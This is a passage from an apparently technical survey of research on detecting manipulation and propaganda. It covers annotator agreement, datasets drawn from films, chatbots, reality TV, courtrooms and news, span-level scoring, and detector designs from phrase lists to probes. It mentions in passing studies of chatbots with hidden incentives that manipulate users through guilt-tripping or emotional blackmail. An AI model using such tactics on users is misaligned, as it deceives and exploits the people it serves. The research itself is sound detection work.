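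For general manipulation in ChatbotManip, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61 and Gwet's AC1 was 0.80. Contro and colleagues calculated both from 100 conversations that three annotators each had read. Alpha works much like kappa when the labels are yes or no, but it can also handle rating scales and missing answers. AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet introduced in 2002, uses the same formula as kappa with a different estimate of chance agreement. If $q$ is the share of "yes" answers, the two estimates are

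$$p_e^{\kappa} = q^2 + (1-q)^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_e^{AC1} = 2q(1-q).$$

Kappa is calculated as if raters might be guessing on every item, at the overall rate of "yes" and "no". In his AC1 statistic, Gwet assumes that they guess only on the hard items, and he takes a lopsided split as a sign that few items are hard. As the split becomes more lopsided, kappa therefore subtracts more chance agreement and AC1 subtracts less.

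Suppose that raters agree on 88% of items and that 80% of their answers are "yes". Kappa's chance agreement is $0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68$, so kappa is $(0.88 - 0.68)/0.32 \approx 0.63$. AC1's chance agreement is $0.32$, so AC1 is $(0.88 - 0.32)/0.68 \approx 0.82$. The hypothetical figures in the next table keep agreement at 88% and change only the share of "yes" answers.

| Share of "yes" answers | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
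|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 80% | 88% | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| 10% | 88% | 0.33 | 0.85 |

The bottom row could come from two people who read the same 100 conversations and each flag ten for emotional blackmail, with only four in common. They agree on 88 conversations, the four they both flagged and the 84 that neither did. But they agree on only a quarter of the 16 that at least one of them flagged. The 84 conversations that neither flagged raise their AC1 score. Kappa is the better guide to whether they can recognise emotional blackmail, which is what a detector has to learn from their labels.

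Contro and colleagues prefer AC1 because their data is lopsided. They describe it as 80% manipulative, 10% persuasive and 10% helpful, although their own counts come to about 60%, 19% and 20%. For single tactics, the choice of statistic matters a great deal:

| Label | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation in general | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Peer pressure | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Fear enhancement | 0.40 | 0.47 |
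| Gaslighting | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Reciprocity pressure | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| Emotional blackmail | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Guilt-tripping | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Negging | 0.17 | 0.50 |

Emotional blackmail and reciprocity pressure have a low alpha and a high AC1, as rare labels do. Negging has a low alpha and only a moderate AC1. Annotators could usually agree that a chatbot was manipulating someone, but they often disagreed about which tactic it was using.

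The figures for gaslighting are odd, because with yes-or-no labels AC1 can't fall noticeably below alpha. Its estimate of chance agreement is never higher than alpha's. One of the figures may come from the seven-point ratings instead, or may be a mistake. Either way, agreement on gaslighting was poor, which is a reason for caution about the finding that 56% of the persuasive conversations contained it.

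### Reality television, courtrooms and synthetic voices

*SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) uses speech that is closer to real life than film dialogue or simulated chats. Its dataset, MultiManip, contains 220 dialogues, half of them manipulative, from transcripts of the reality show *Survivor*, in which contestants form alliances and vote each other out. Unlike MentalManip, it includes group conversations, where one person may manipulate another through a third. The contestants don't speak scripted lines as film actors do, but the show rewards them for misleading each other, and they all know this. A detector trained on *Survivor* could learn to recognise manipulation between equals playing a strategic game but miss it in a marriage.

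Llama 3.1 70B did the first round of filtering, so MultiManip also leans toward manipulation that a language model can spot. Five students then labelled every dialogue, with a recommended limit of 20 a day to prevent fatigue. Their kappa was 0.429, which means that two of them agreed roughly 71% of the time if about half of their votes were "yes", compared with 82% for the film dialogues. They found anger, shaming and persuasion fairly easy to label, but struggled with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. Feigned innocence is hard to tell from real innocence without knowing what the person did.

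*CLAIM* (Sheshanarayana, Magar and colleagues, 2025) introduces LegalCon, a dataset of 1,063 conversations built from courtroom transcripts, 663 of them manipulative. Many are around 1,000 words long, far longer than the film dialogues. Some are arguments before the US Supreme Court, while others come from television programmes such as *Paternity Court* and *The People's Court*, which the researchers acknowledge are staged. If manipulation is more common in one of these sources than the other, a detector could do well partly by learning to tell the television programmes from the Supreme Court arguments.

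Courtrooms also make it unusually hard to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, because arguing for one side is a lawyer's job. One of LegalCon's 11 manipulative techniques is "persuasion", which the researchers define as influencing people by reasoning or appealing to their interests. This raises the same problem as "logical reasoning" in the film checklist. Unlike MentalManip, however, LegalCon records who the main manipulator is.

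The four researchers labelled LegalCon themselves, with some help from language models' suggestions. On a test of 100 dialogues, their agreement (kappa) was 0.68 on whether there was manipulation and 0.59 on who was responsible, while alpha was 0.41 for the techniques. The first figure is higher than MentalManip's, but people who wrote the definitions together are likely to apply them alike, so it doesn't show that others would choose the same labels.

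Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Mental Manipulation in Speech via Synthetic Multi-Speaker Dialogue*, converted the film dialogues to speech. They couldn't use the original soundtracks, because the corpus has no timings that link its lines to the films and the studios' licences would have prevented them from sharing the audio. Instead, they generated each line with one of six synthetic voices and joined the lines with pauses of a fifth of a second. The dataset, SpeechMentalManip, has 609 manipulative clips and 90 others. The speakers never interrupt or talk over each other, and the synthetic voices may deliver a threat or a guilt trip less convincingly than an actor would. The clips are therefore a better test of how synthetic speech changes a listener's judgement than of how manipulators sound.

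None of these datasets is large, and some researchers generate new examples from the ones they have. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) prompts a language model to combine lines from two dialogues with the same label into a new one, changing the roles, theme and tone. The model has to explain why the originals do or don't contain manipulation and make sure that the new dialogue matches them. This is cheap, but the new label depends on how the model judges manipulation, which human labels are supposed to correct.

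Researchers can also recruit real users, though this is harder. The participants in *The Hidden Puppet Master* each picked a question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. The researchers knew which hidden incentive, if any, each chatbot had, and participants rated their beliefs before and after the conversation. These conversations are closer to ordinary chatbot use than any that a model writes alone. But knowing that a chatbot's instructions included a hidden incentive doesn't show whether its replies contain a manipulative tactic, so someone still has to read them.

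### What happens to the disputed cases

The consensus version of MentalManip leaves out the 1,085 dialogues, 27% of the total, on which annotators disagreed. Dropping them gives cleaner labels, and detectors score somewhat better without them. But the disputed dialogues are probably the most like the messages that people would want help with, since someone who receives an obvious threat rarely needs software to identify it.

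Unanimity among three people is also limited evidence that a dialogue is a clear case. If 70% of all possible readers would call a dialogue manipulative, three readers picked at random will all say "yes" 34% of the time and all say "no" 3% of the time. A dataset that keeps only unanimous labels would therefore include more than a third of such dialogues as if they were clear cases, and a few would have the label that most readers reject.

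Chen and colleagues tested the consensus labels by having eight student volunteers judge 100 dialogues from the consensus version, half of which the original students had labelled manipulative. When the volunteers worked from text, their majority verdict matched the original label on 41 of the 50 non-manipulative dialogues but only 31 of the 50 manipulative ones, or 72 in total. When they listened to the synthetic audio, they matched the original label on 56 of the 100 dialogues, while random guessing would match about 50.

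Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the volunteers had only written definitions and guidelines, while the original students also had tutorials and supervision. The artificial voices may explain much of the further drop for audio. But the 19 reversals on text are still a problem for anyone who treats the consensus labels as the truth, because three people had already agreed that those dialogues were manipulative.

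An alternative is to keep every case and record how each annotator voted. A detector could then learn that two in three readers found a message manipulative, and its warning could say so. Contro and colleagues collected ratings that would allow this, but converted them to yes or no to train their detectors, counting a conversation as manipulative if its average rating was at least 4. That is the neutral midpoint of their 1-to-7 scale, so a conversation the annotators were undecided about would get the same label as one they were all sure was manipulative.

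### Whose judgement, and in which language

Forty-one people, including Chen and colleagues' volunteers, supplied the human judgements for MentalManip, ChatbotManip, MultiManip, LegalCon and SpeechMentalManip. At least 30 of them were students. Of the 17 who labelled the film dialogues, 14 were women and 11 were Asian. Of the seven who labelled ChatbotManip, six were white, six were between 25 and 34, and all had at least a bachelor's degree.

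Students may recognise guilt trips well but still read some messages differently, because their experience differs, from the people detectors are meant to protect. Those people include pensioners who get calls from scammers and people who have lived with a controlling partner. "I just want to know where you are" may sound affectionate to a 20-year-old and alarming to someone who has left an abusive marriage. Neither reader is careless, so more training wouldn't necessarily make them agree. Wang and colleagues found no notable difference in agreement between men and women, but only three of their students were men, so they were unlikely to detect one.

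All of these datasets are in English, and translating them would solve only part of the problem. The list of 175 key phrases and many of the cues that labellers pick up on depend on English idiom. Families also differ in what they consider normal, so a translated dialogue might need a new label. A mother who reminds her son of everything she gave up for him may be guilt-tripping him in one household and stating an accepted obligation in another. Khanna and colleagues and Sheshanarayana and colleagues both name wider cultural or linguistic coverage as future work. Multilingual labelling is further along for persuasion in public media, where a 2024 competition called SemEval used about 10,000 memes in several languages.

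## Marking manipulative passages in news and social media posts

Detectors for news and social media posts grew out of research on propaganda, which has developed largely separately from research on manipulation in conversations. Their task is usually harder than labelling a whole dialogue, because it requires marking the exact words that use a manipulative tactic and identifying the tactic. Researchers in this area call these tactics propaganda techniques or persuasion techniques.

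Earlier propaganda detectors judged whole articles, and their builders often gave each article its outlet's label. Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues point out in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (2019) that propagandistic outlets sometimes publish objective articles to gain credibility, while respected outlets sometimes promote an agenda. Marking passages avoids this problem and lets readers see why a system flagged an article.

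### The Propaganda Techniques Corpus

Da San Martino and colleagues collected 451 news articles, 372 of them from outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check classed as propagandistic. There was no standard list of propaganda techniques, and existing lists ranged from seven in a 1939 account to 69 on Wikipedia when the researchers checked. They chose 18. Some are emotional, such as loaded language (words with strong emotional implications), appeals to fear and flag-waving. Others are faulty arguments, such as the straw man, which replaces an opponent's position with one that is easier to refute.

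The researchers hired professional annotators because, in early trials, ordinary people rarely recognised propaganda for views they already held. Two pairs of professionals each marked about half of the articles, working independently at first. Their agreement on which passages to mark was 0.30 for one pair and 0.34 for the other, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They often disagreed, mainly because one annotator had missed a passage the other had marked, rather than because they had chosen different labels.

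Each pair then met with a third person to settle the differences, and they kept 53% of the passages that only one annotator had marked. The work took 395 hours and produced 7,485 labelled passages. These labels are probably better than any one annotator's, but the passages kept after only one annotator marked them show how much a trained reader working alone can miss. A detector that correctly marks a passage both annotators overlooked gets a lower score.

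### Scoring a partly correct passage

Suppose that an article contains this sentence:

> If this bill passes, criminals will flood our peaceful streets and nobody stays safe.

The annotators mark the last ten words, from "criminals" to "safe", as an appeal to fear. The system marks eight words, "bill passes, criminals will flood our peaceful streets", six of which the annotators also mark.

If only exact matches counted, the system would get nothing for this. Da San Martino and colleagues instead give partial credit. Precision is the share of the system's passage that is right, or 6 out of 8 (75%). Recall is the share of the annotators' passage that the system found, or 6 out of 10 (60%). F1 is then

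$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67.$$

The official measure counts characters instead of words, which gives 76% and 65% for this sentence. For a whole collection, the formulas are

$$P = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s,\,t} \frac{|s \cap t|}{|s|} \qquad \text{and} \qquad R = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{s,\,t} \frac{|s \cap t|}{|t|},$$

where $S$ is the set of passages the system marked, $T$ is the set the annotators marked, and $|s \cap t|$ is the length of the overlap between two passages.

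Dividing by the number of passages gives each one equal weight, whatever its length. If the system also marks a phrase elsewhere that isn't manipulative, its precision falls to 37.5%, the average of 75% and 0%. When the task includes naming the technique, an overlap counts only if the labels match. A system that marked the same eight words as loaded language would score zero for them, although "flood" is arguably loaded language too.

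In the paper on a 2020 competition, the divisors $|s|$ and $|t|$ in the formulas are swapped. This is probably a misprint, because under the printed version a system that marked an entire article as one passage could get a precision above 100%.

### The competitions

Most progress on this task has come through shared tasks, which are competitions where teams build systems for the same data. *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection* (2019) describes the first on the 18 techniques. The scores were so low that the organisers simplified the task for SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions. For *SemEval-2020 Task 11*, Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2020) merged or dropped the rarest techniques, leaving 14, and split the work into two parts. One part was to mark passages that used any of the techniques, and the other was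 to name the technique in passages already marked. The data grew to 536 articles with 8,981 labelled passages, and 44 teams submitted results.

| Task | Techniques | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the passage and name the technique (original 2019 paper) | 18 | 0.226 |
| Mark the passage and name the technique (NLP4IF-2019) | 18 | 0.249 |
| Mark the passage only (SemEval-2020) | 14 | 0.517 |
| Name the technique in a given passage (SemEval-2020) | 14 | 0.637 |

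The SemEval figures include the organisers' corrections for a bug in their scoring software. The rise from 0.249 to 0.637 is weak evidence of progress because the later task, which supplied the passages to classify, was much easier. In real use, a detector has to find the passages before classifying them, and its mistakes in finding them carry over into the classification.

The winners were Hitachi for marking passages and ApplicaAI for naming techniques. Both combined several language models from BERT's generation. ApplicaAI's system scored 0.78 on loaded language, the most common technique, but below 0.5 on appeals to fear. It scored only 0.08 on a merged category of two rare techniques, including the bandwagon appeal ("everyone else is doing it").

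The competition also showed that a score on familiar data can be misleading. Teams could submit results on a practice set as often as they liked and see their scores. The team that led on that set, with an F1 of 0.53, scored 0.37 on the final test and came 25th.

Later competitions extended the task to more languages and formats. SemEval-2023 Task 3 used news articles in several languages from 2020 to mid-2022, on topics such as COVID-19, climate change and abortion. Its organisers called the tactics persuasion techniques instead of propaganda techniques, as a 2021 SemEval task on memes had done. SemEval's *Call for Participation* gives the aim as understanding "what makes a text persuasive". Teams also had to identify an article's genre and how it framed its subject. The following year's task was on memes, which are difficult because the words may be harmless without the picture. *SemEval-2024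 Task 4* (Dimitrov, Alam and colleagues, 2024) describes data in four languages, including three surprise test sets.

### Telegram posts and newer models

In 2025, UNLP, a workshop on processing Ukrainian, held a competition on detecting manipulation in Telegram posts. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026) reports that the competition's dataset had about 9,500 posts from Ukrainian channels, in Ukrainian and Russian. The organisers labelled the posts using a modified subset of the SemEval list. Teams had to name the techniques in each post and mark the passages containing them.

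*Hidden Persuasion* (Akhynko, Kosovan and Trokhymovych, 2025) describes a system that came second at naming techniques and third at marking passages. To name techniques, the team fine-tuned Gemma 2, a large language model from Google, by training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. A second classifier then adjusted the thresholds for reporting a technique. To mark passages, they used XLM-RoBERTa, an older and smaller model that labels a text piece by piece. Hitachi had used XLM-RoBERTa as one of its models in 2020, so a five-year-old design was still competitive at finding where a passage starts and ends. But we can't conclude from one team's choices that large language models are bad at this, and the models available in 2026 are much stronger than Gemma 2. The rankings also only compare the systems with each other, and all of them could have missed most of the passages.

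In another 2025 competition, SlavicNLP, participants labeled whole paragraphs from parliamentary debates and social media in Slavic languages. This is less informative than marking exact passages, but it avoids disagreements about where a passage begins. The competition's corpus has labels for 25 techniques, while a 2024 Polish disinformation dataset has labels for 11. Scores from datasets with such different lists aren't comparable, since a system choosing among 25 labels has more ways to be wrong.

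### Posts that misreport their source

All of these competitions cover only manipulation that a reader can detect from the text, or from the text and picture. Da San Martino and colleagues left out card stacking, presenting only the facts that favour one side, because an annotator would have to check other sources to spot it. Some of the most effective manipulation may therefore go unlabelled.

*ManiTweet* (Huang, Chan and colleagues, 2023) covers a related task that does need a source. The detector receives a tweet and the news article it comments on, and predicts whether the tweet misrepresents the article. In the paper's example, an article reports that critics have praised a film by Jane Doe. A tweet calls the film a complete disaster and says John Smith directed it. Calling the film a disaster is an opinion, but naming Smith as the director changes a fact, which can't be detected from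 the tweet's wording alone. The detector also has to mark "John Smith" in the tweet and "Jane Doe" in the article.

The dataset has 3,636 tweets and 2,688 articles. Real tweets seldom misrepresent the article, so Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT write most of the examples by swapping one name, place or event for another. People checked the results, and 3,116 of these tweets were used for training and tuning. The final test used 520 tweets by real people, which were harder to label. Agreement between a crowdworker and a graduate student, measured by kappa, was 0.93 on the machine-written tweets and 0.73 on the human ones.

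| System | F1 for detecting a manipulated tweet |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no examples | 0.52 |
| ChatGPT, two examples | 0.65 |
| ChatGPT, four examples | 0.55 |
| Small fine-tuned model | 0.73 |
| The same model, with help from ChatGPT | 0.73 |
| One graduate student | 0.90 |

The fine-tuned model often misclassified opinions as distortions. In the combined system, ChatGPT identified the opinions first, which raised the score from 0.726 to 0.735. Giving ChatGPT more examples may have hurt because the articles were long and the prompt became unwieldy. The ChatGPT version was GPT-3.5, so these results are weak evidence of how a 2026 model would do with the same articles. The advantage of having the source should last longer, because even a much better model can't determine who directed an obscure film from the tweet alone.

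Huang and colleagues define manipulation as *intentional* misrepresentation, but their labels record only whether the tweet and article differ. A tweet by someone who misremembers the director gets the same label as a tweet by someone who lies. When they ran their detector on a million tweets, it flagged more of the tweets about false news stories than of those about true ones. They suggest that readers of unreliable outlets may distort articles by accident, which is a reasonable explanation, but their definition excludes accidental distortion.

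### Loaded language in an honest cause

The main objection to the technique lists is that honest people use many of the same techniques. During a measles outbreak, a doctor might write that unvaccinated children could die. This fits the corpus definition of an appeal to fear because it builds support for vaccination by making people anxious about the alternative. But the danger is real, and on Noggle's account of manipulation, fear that suits the situation isn't a mistake. In the 2020 task paper, the example of repetition is Martin Luther King's "I have a dream", and the example of name calling is a World Health Organization warning that calls the coronavirus "Public Enemy Number 1".

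The objection is more serious for some techniques than for others. A straw man misrepresents someone's view whatever the cause, while loaded language can be an accurate description of something terrible. Unfortunately, the techniques that are the weakest evidence of manipulation are also the most common. Loaded language and name calling make up 51% of the labels in the 2019 corpus. Straw men, red herrings, whataboutism, false choices between two options and causal oversimplification, which all involve faulty reasoning, together make up about 7%.

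The designers largely accept this. They told annotators to look for techniques and ignore the message, so the labels were not meant to show whether a writer was right or sincere. In the 2020 paper, Da San Martino and colleagues describe automatic detection as a way to teach people to spot techniques, and say a system should make clear that not everything that looks like propaganda is propaganda. The newer name, "persuasion techniques", is also weaker than "propaganda techniques". The UNLP organisers, however, used a variant of the same list for a competition on "detecting manipulation", a stronger name that again makes the labels sound like judgements of the writer.

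This reply works well for a tool that highlights "children could die", labels it an appeal to fear and leaves readers to decide whether the fear is justified. It works less well if software adds up the labels. Da San Martino and colleagues suggested in 2019 that passage labels could contribute to an overall decision about an article and help explain why a system had flagged an entire outlet. Half of the labels are for loaded language and name calling, so a simple count would mostly measure how heated the writing is. An angry but accurate appeal for famine relief could get a worse score than a calm article that leaves out every fact on the other side.

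## Building a detector

Searching for stock phrases is the easiest way to look for manipulation in a conversation. The program compares a text with a list of phrases and outputs the sentences that match. Wang and colleagues used their 175 key phrases only to find candidate dialogues and never scored the list as a detector, but their matching rule shows what would go wrong. For an eight-word phrase such as "You would do it if you love me," a sentence had to contain at least 80% of the words, so seven were enough. The rule therefore catches "You would do it if you cared about me." But it doesn't specify word order, so it would apparently also catch a friendly invitation such as "I would love it if you would do it with me."

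Other phrases on the list, such as "I do not remember," are usually innocent. The list would also probably miss the mother who supposes she'll spend Christmas alone. When Wang and colleagues plotted their dialogues by meaning, the manipulative and non-manipulative ones were thoroughly mixed. An emotion classifier didn't separate them either, since joy and anger were the two most common emotions in both groups. Manipulation would be easier to tell apart from small talk, but a useful detector needs more than vocabulary and mood.

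### Small models trained on labelled examples

The next cheapest design is a fine-tuned encoder. An encoder is a language model that converts text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, rather than writing replies. Developers add a final layer that turns those numbers into a probability of manipulation, then adjust the model on labelled dialogues until its outputs match the labels.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, an encoder from 2019, on about 1,750 film dialogues. They compared it with Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned on the same dialogues, and with GPT-4 Turbo, which they only prompted.

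| Method | Model and release year | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with no examples | GPT-4 Turbo (2023) | 65.7% | 0.629 |
| Prompt with three examples | GPT-4 Turbo (2023) | 72.4% | 0.683 |
| Fine-tuning | RoBERTa-base (2019) | 76.6% | 0.700 |
| Fine-tuning | Llama-2-13B (2023) | 76.8% | 0.731 |

These scores are for the consensus dialogues, on which all three annotators agreed. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each possible answer, here "manipulative" and "not manipulative." With no examples, GPT-4 Turbo found 272 of the 399 manipulative dialogues in the test set and wrongly flagged 73 of the other 184. Its F1 was 0.73 for "manipulative" and 0.53 for "not manipulative," so its macro F1 was 0.63. Macro F1 is useful because a detector can't raise it much by flagging everything.

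A few thousand labels therefore helped more than a much larger model, at least in 2024. But the labels had to be for manipulation, since fine-tuning on existing datasets about stress, hate speech and similar problems gave much worse results.

Long conversations can exceed the input limit of small encoders. BERT can read at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, and the simulated chats in ChatbotManip average more than 700. Contro and colleagues fine-tuned Longformer and DeBERTa, two encoders that accept longer texts. They also tried having BERT encode each sentence separately and passing the encodings, in order, to a BiLSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory network). A BiLSTM is a small network that goes through a sequence once forwards and once backwards, keeping a running memory as it goes. Theirs outputs eight probabilities, one for each of the seven tactics and one for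 manipulation in general.

BERT with BiLSTM performed worst on reciprocity pressure, with an F1 of 0.28, even though reading in both directions should help with tactics that are spread over a conversation. A chatbot using this tactic might do the user a small favour at the start and ask for a subscription eight turns later.

| Detector on ChatbotManip | Release year | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Average F1 |
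|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no examples | 2025 | 75% | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| BERT with BiLSTM | 2018 (BERT) | 68% | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 2024 | 77% | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no examples | 2024 | 78% | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Longformer, fine-tuned | 2020 | 78% | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 2021 | 78% | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

Contro and colleagues write that the fine-tuned small models had lower accuracy but higher F1 than the prompted ones. Their figures don't support this. Longformer and DeBERTa tied for the highest accuracy and had the lowest F1 scores of all the detectors tested. The description fits only BERT with BiLSTM, and even that was slightly behind Gemini. The better conclusion is that one of the three small models kept up with the large ones.

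Most users would first ask whether a conversation is manipulative at all. On that label, Gemini had an F1 of 0.91 and BERT with BiLSTM scored 0.81. About two-thirds of the conversations were manipulative, so a detector that always answered "yes" would score about 0.80. Unlike such a detector, BERT with BiLSTM correctly identified some harmless conversations, but that adds little to its F1. Across the seven tactics, the two detectors had the same average, 0.57.

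### Asking a large model

Prompting needs little or no labelled data. Wang and colleagues' plain prompt asks a model whether a dialogue contains elements of mental manipulation and tells it to answer only yes or no. The few-shot version adds two manipulative dialogues and one harmless one, with the right answers. With these examples, GPT-4 Turbo found 44 more manipulative dialogues in the test set and raised only five more false alarms.

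Examples made almost no difference on ChatbotManip. Adding five labelled conversations left Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.62 and moved Claude 3.7 from 0.58 to 0.57. Contro and colleagues had already defined every tactic in the prompt, which may have given the models most of the information that examples usually provide.

The models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well score higher. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.6-Flash, which did poorly as zero-shot judges in the airline study, are the cheaper models in their families, so their results are weak evidence of how well the strongest models would do.

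### Stating each speaker's intent first

Ma, Na and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting*, split the question into three model calls. The first two each take the whole dialogue and return one sentence about what one speaker is trying to do. The third takes the dialogue and both sentences and answers yes or no. In symbols,

$$i_A = \text{LLM}(D, p_A), \qquad i_B = \text{LLM}(D, p_B), \qquad r = \text{LLM}(D, i_A, i_B, p_M),$$

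where $D$ is the dialogue, $i_A$ and $i_B$ are the two intent summaries, $r$ is the verdict and each $p$ is the prompt for that call.

In one example film dialogue, George turns up to see his daughter Kristina after a long absence. She tells him he can't just say he loves her and have everything be okay. He says she can call him Dad. She says she is angry and asks him to leave her alone, but he apologises, promises to make things right and asks to walk with her. She finally says, "Do what you want, it's a free country."

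With the plain prompt, the model gets only this exchange and the question. It might return "no," because George is apologetic and threatens nobody. With the intent-aware prompt, it first generates the summaries. Kristina's published summary is that she is frustrated and angry, that George's past actions have damaged their relationship, and that declaring love isn't enough to mend it. George's is that he wants to reconnect as her father. The final call might then return "yes," since the summaries make it easier to see that he is pressing for something she doesn't want to give. Both verdicts are illustrative, because Ma and colleagues published the summaries for this dialogue but not the model's answers.

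The example also shows how the method could go wrong. George's summary presents what he says as sincere, and Kristina's leaves out her request to be left alone. The final call still includes the dialogue, but a charitable summary could make a manipulator look better than he should.

Ma and colleagues tested the method with a 2023 version of GPT-4 on about 875 of the consensus dialogues.

| Prompt | Missed cases | False alarms | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
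|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 187 | 96 | 67.7% | 0.649 |
| Three examples | 180 | 94 | 68.7% | 0.659 |
| "Think step by step" | 159 | 101 | 70.3% | 0.670 |
| Intent-aware | 130 | 110 | 72.6% | 0.685 |

Ma and colleagues report a 7.2% relative gain in accuracy over the plain prompt, or 4.9 percentage points. Their method found 57 more manipulative dialogues and raised 14 more false alarms. They consider this a good trade-off because they want to catch manipulation early.

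The comparison is less convincing than it looks. The step-by-step prompt told the model to answer only "yes" or "no", so it had nowhere to write its reasoning. Some of the benefit of the intent summaries may come from letting the model write something before it answers. The few-shot prompt also used two harmless dialogues and one manipulative one. Wang and colleagues used the opposite mix and scored 0.683, almost the same as the intent-aware score. The test dialogues were different, but changing the three examples may help as much as two extra model calls.

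Ma and colleagues also had two people check the summaries for 50 manipulative dialogues, and 82% of the summaries identified the right manipulator. The check didn't cover harmless dialogues, where a model asked for a motive might invent a sinister one.

### Listing behaviour before judging it

SELF-PERCEPT, which Khanna and colleagues proposed along with the *Survivor* dataset, has two stages. In the first, the model lists each speaker's statements and behaviour, notes where words and actions don't match, and identifies any persuasive techniques. In the second, it uses this list to determine whether there is manipulation and of what type. In one of their examples, a three-way argument, one contestant tells another that he acts "like a little girl." The first stage lists this as a gendered insult meant to demean him, and the second outputs "yes" and "shaming or belittlement."

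Unlike intent-aware prompting, the published second-stage prompts contain only the list, not the dialogue, so anything the first stage leaves out is lost. They also allow only one type of manipulation, even though many dialogues have several labels. The step-by-step prompt that Khanna and colleagues used for comparison allowed several types.

On the *Survivor* dialogues, GPT-4o (2024) had a reported F1 of 0.37 with SELF-PERCEPT, 0.34 with the step-by-step prompt and 0.16 with a plain prompt. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B, in the same order, were 0.34, 0.10 and 0.29. On the film dialogues, GPT-4o's F1 rose from 0.38 with a plain prompt to 0.47.

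These figures are inconsistent. GPT-4o's precision on the *Survivor* dialogues was 0.31 and its recall 0.20. F1 can't be higher than the mean of precision and recall, even after averaging over several labels. If Khanna and colleagues averaged all three measures the same way, F1 could be at most about 0.26, but they report 0.37. They also report F1 for each tactic in the film dialogues. No tactic scores above 0.15 with SELF-PERCEPT, which is hard to reconcile with 0.47 overall, and the few-shot prompt does at least as well on all 11. Listing behaviour first is a reasonable idea, but these results are poor evidence that it works.

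### Several cooperating model calls

The most elaborate prompting design is CLAIM, which Sheshanarayana and colleagues built for their courtroom transcripts. It first summarises what the plaintiff and the defendant each want, then uses four model calls, or agents. A detector classifies whether there is manipulation, an analyser identifies the main manipulator and the techniques, an evidence agent checks those answers against the dialogue, and a meta agent combines everything into the final labels.

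In the paper's example, a woman is suing for $3,375 she says she is owed for her services, and the defendant has a counterclaim. CLAIM classifies the plaintiff as manipulating the court through emotional appeal, narrative framing and character attack. The evidence agent is supposed to make the verdict traceable, but its published output only repeats the analyser's labels without quoting a line that supports them, which would give a lawyer little basis for contesting the verdict.

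| Task on LegalCon (F1) | Mistral 7B, no examples | Mistral 7B, five examples | Intent summaries only | CLAIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there manipulation? | 0.518 | 0.664 | 0.670 | 0.727 |
| Who is the main manipulator? | 0.340 | 0.489 | 0.464 | 0.602 |
| Which techniques? | 0.139 | 0.212 | 0.245 | 0.235 |

CLAIM's agents are copies of Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, fine-tuned on LegalCon. The first two columns are for the same model with prompting alone. CLAIM therefore had two advantages, splitting the task among agents and training on LegalCon, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The natural comparison would have been a single fine-tuned Mistral 7B answering all three questions. Fine-tuning alone produced larger gains than this on the film dialogues, so it may well explain most of the improvement.

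The test set was also small, at about 160 conversations. CLAIM's accuracy on the first question was 73.1%, against 66.7% for the few-shot prompt, a difference of about ten conversations. CLAIM improved most clearly at identifying the manipulator, which matters in a courtroom and which most other detectors don't attempt. For identifying techniques, the full system had a slightly lower F1 than the intent summaries alone.

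### Reading a model's internal activations

All the designs so far use what a model outputs. A probe instead uses its activations, the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes text. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total to a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $h$ is the list of activations at some point in the conversation, $w$ and $b$ are learned from labelled examples, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Only $w$ and $b$ need training, and the language model itself doesn't change. Probes are cheap to run, since one pass through a conversation can give a score at every turn without the model writing anything. The main requirement is access to the model's internals, which companies selling a model as an online service usually don't give.

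*How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) used linear probes to track whether the listener in a multi-turn conversation had been persuaded, which strategy the persuader used and what the listener's personality was like. In machine-written conversations, signs of successful persuasion appeared only in the last one or two turns, while in conversations between people they peaked around the middle. A detector trained on simulated chats may therefore learn to expect these signs too late in human conversations.

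The researchers suggest probing for manipulation as future work. This would need labels for the tactics used rather than for whether someone was persuaded, because people can be persuaded by good reasons or can resist a guilt trip. Even a probe that tracked persuasion accurately might not detect manipulative tactics.

### Why naming the tactic is harder

Every dataset with both tasks shows a large drop between spotting manipulation and naming the tactic.

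| Dataset and detector | F1 for spotting manipulation | F1 for naming tactics |
|---|---|---|
| MentalManip, GPT-4 Turbo with examples | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| MentalManip, fine-tuned Llama-2-13B | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| ChatbotManip, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| ChatbotManip, BERT with BiLSTM | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| LegalCon, CLAIM | 0.73 | 0.24 |

The rows use different kinds of F1, so scores are best compared within a row, not between rows. The MentalManip drop is especially striking because Wang and colleagues' prompt for naming tactics told the model that the dialogue was manipulative. In real use, a detector would first have to determine whether it was.

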